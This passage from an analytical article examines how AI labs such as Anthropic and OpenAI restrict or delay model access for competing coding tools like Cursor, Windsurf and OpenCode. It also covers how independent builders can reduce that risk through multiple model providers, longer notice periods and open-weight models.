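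But a token limit would have controlled the cost whichever harness customers used. Anthropic could have sold a subscription with a fixed allowance and let customers use it in OpenCode or Claude Code. OpenAI partly did this. After the block, OpenCode's creator announced that OpenAI would let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. Codex was well behind Claude Code at the time, so OpenAI had more to gain from allowing this. But its decision makes it hard to argue that technical reasons prevent subscriptions from working in outside harnesses.

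### Late models and tight limits

A lab can hurt a builder by delaying its access to new models, without cutting off its supply. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, and a builder gets each one a month late. The builder's users are a model behind half the time, and anyone who wants the newest has a reason to try the lab's product. The two documented examples are Windsurf's lack of access to Claude 4 at launch and OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra from Cursor. In both cases, a rival lab owned the builder or seemed about to.

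Rate limits are harder to judge because outsiders rarely know how much spare capacity a lab has. In spring 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had made Claude Code worse, banned corporate accounts without warning and taken Claude Code away from a new subscriber on the $20 plan after a few days. Gergely suggests that a shortage of computing power may explain much of this. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold, but growth was closer to 80-fold.

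Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It doubled the five-hour usage limits in Claude Code for most paid plans and substantially raised the API limits for its Opus models. This is evidence against a plan to deny supply to outside developers, because the shortage had also hurt Claude Code's customers and the new capacity also helped API customers. Anthropic could still have favoured its own product by giving it more than its fair share of the new chips.

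### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

The State of AI reports that a few hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would increase the computing power that supported Claude inside Cursor. Yet Anthropic had every reason to leave Cursor that OpenAI had. SpaceX owned a competing lab, which had reportedly trained on Claude's replies. Kaplan's reasoning about Windsurf also suggested that it would be odd to sell Claude to SpaceX.

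The SpaceX data centre is one likely reason. IDC thinks access to SpaceX's chips may have mattered more to Anthropic than competition from Cursor and Grok. If so, SpaceX was protected because Anthropic needed its chips. A small builder has no data centre to rent to its supplier, so it can't expect the same treatment.

OpenAI's departure would also have made Cursor a more valuable customer for Anthropic, since a lab gains most from supplying a rival's product when another lab has just stopped supplying it. Many developers who lost GPT models in Cursor would have switched to Claude there, and Anthropic would have earned money from them without having to persuade them to install Claude Code.

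Grok Build now sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Before SpaceX bought Cursor, Auld had argued that the two labs would cut Cursor off rather than let SpaceX's AI unit see logs of how developers used their models. Labs do use model supply against competitors, but so far they have supplied even a competitor's product when the price or the protections were good enough.

The record is more reassuring for independent builders than the number of disputes suggests. Apart from the limits on subscriptions, each cut-off or threat concerned another lab, or a product that another lab owned or was expected to buy. None shows a lab ending API supply to an independent coding product just because it had become too successful. A builder could still lose access to a lab's models if it agrees to sell itself to a rival lab. That risk could lower its sale price or rule out some buyers, even if no lab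 ever cuts it off.

### What a builder can use instead

A coding tool is hurt less by losing one lab's models if it can offer others. Windsurf could recommend Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day it announced the loss of Claude. Cursor would still have had Claude, Gemini, Grok and open models if OpenAI had left. IDC reports that Grok 4.6 had already gained meaningful use among Cursor's customers.

Some companies have also found that they need the most expensive models less than they thought. Sapiom, a start-up that Anthropic has backed, replaced its harness with OpenCode and expects to cut its AI spending by 25%. The consultancy Codestrap says its customers' costs fell 97% after it built a platform that sends most tasks to small Google and OpenAI models. The Next Web reports both figures, but they come from the companies themselves, and Codestrap is selling the platform. The figures show that cheaper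 models can handle a lot of work, but not how often those models fail on the hardest tasks.

A substitute model also has to be acceptable to customers. Windsurf called Gemini a strong substitute, yet it kept looking for Claude capacity and recommending Claude. If developers choose a product because it offers a particular model, some will leave when it loses that model, even if the replacement scores as well on benchmarks. A large product can survive that loss more easily than a start-up still trying to win its first business customers.

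Longer notice also helps. Windsurf had less than a week to find new capacity, while Cursor had 76 days because its contract provided for that much notice. In 76 days a builder can test other models, rewrite its instructions and warn its customers. A small company may not be able to stop a lab from leaving, but it can realistically ask for a longer notice period.

Open weights offer the strongest protection against losing access to a model. A builder that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 can keep running and training it within the terms of its licence, whatever Moonshot decides to sell next. If Moonshot kept its later models private, the builder's copy would gradually fall behind, but Moonshot couldn't stop the builder's product from working by cutting off supply.
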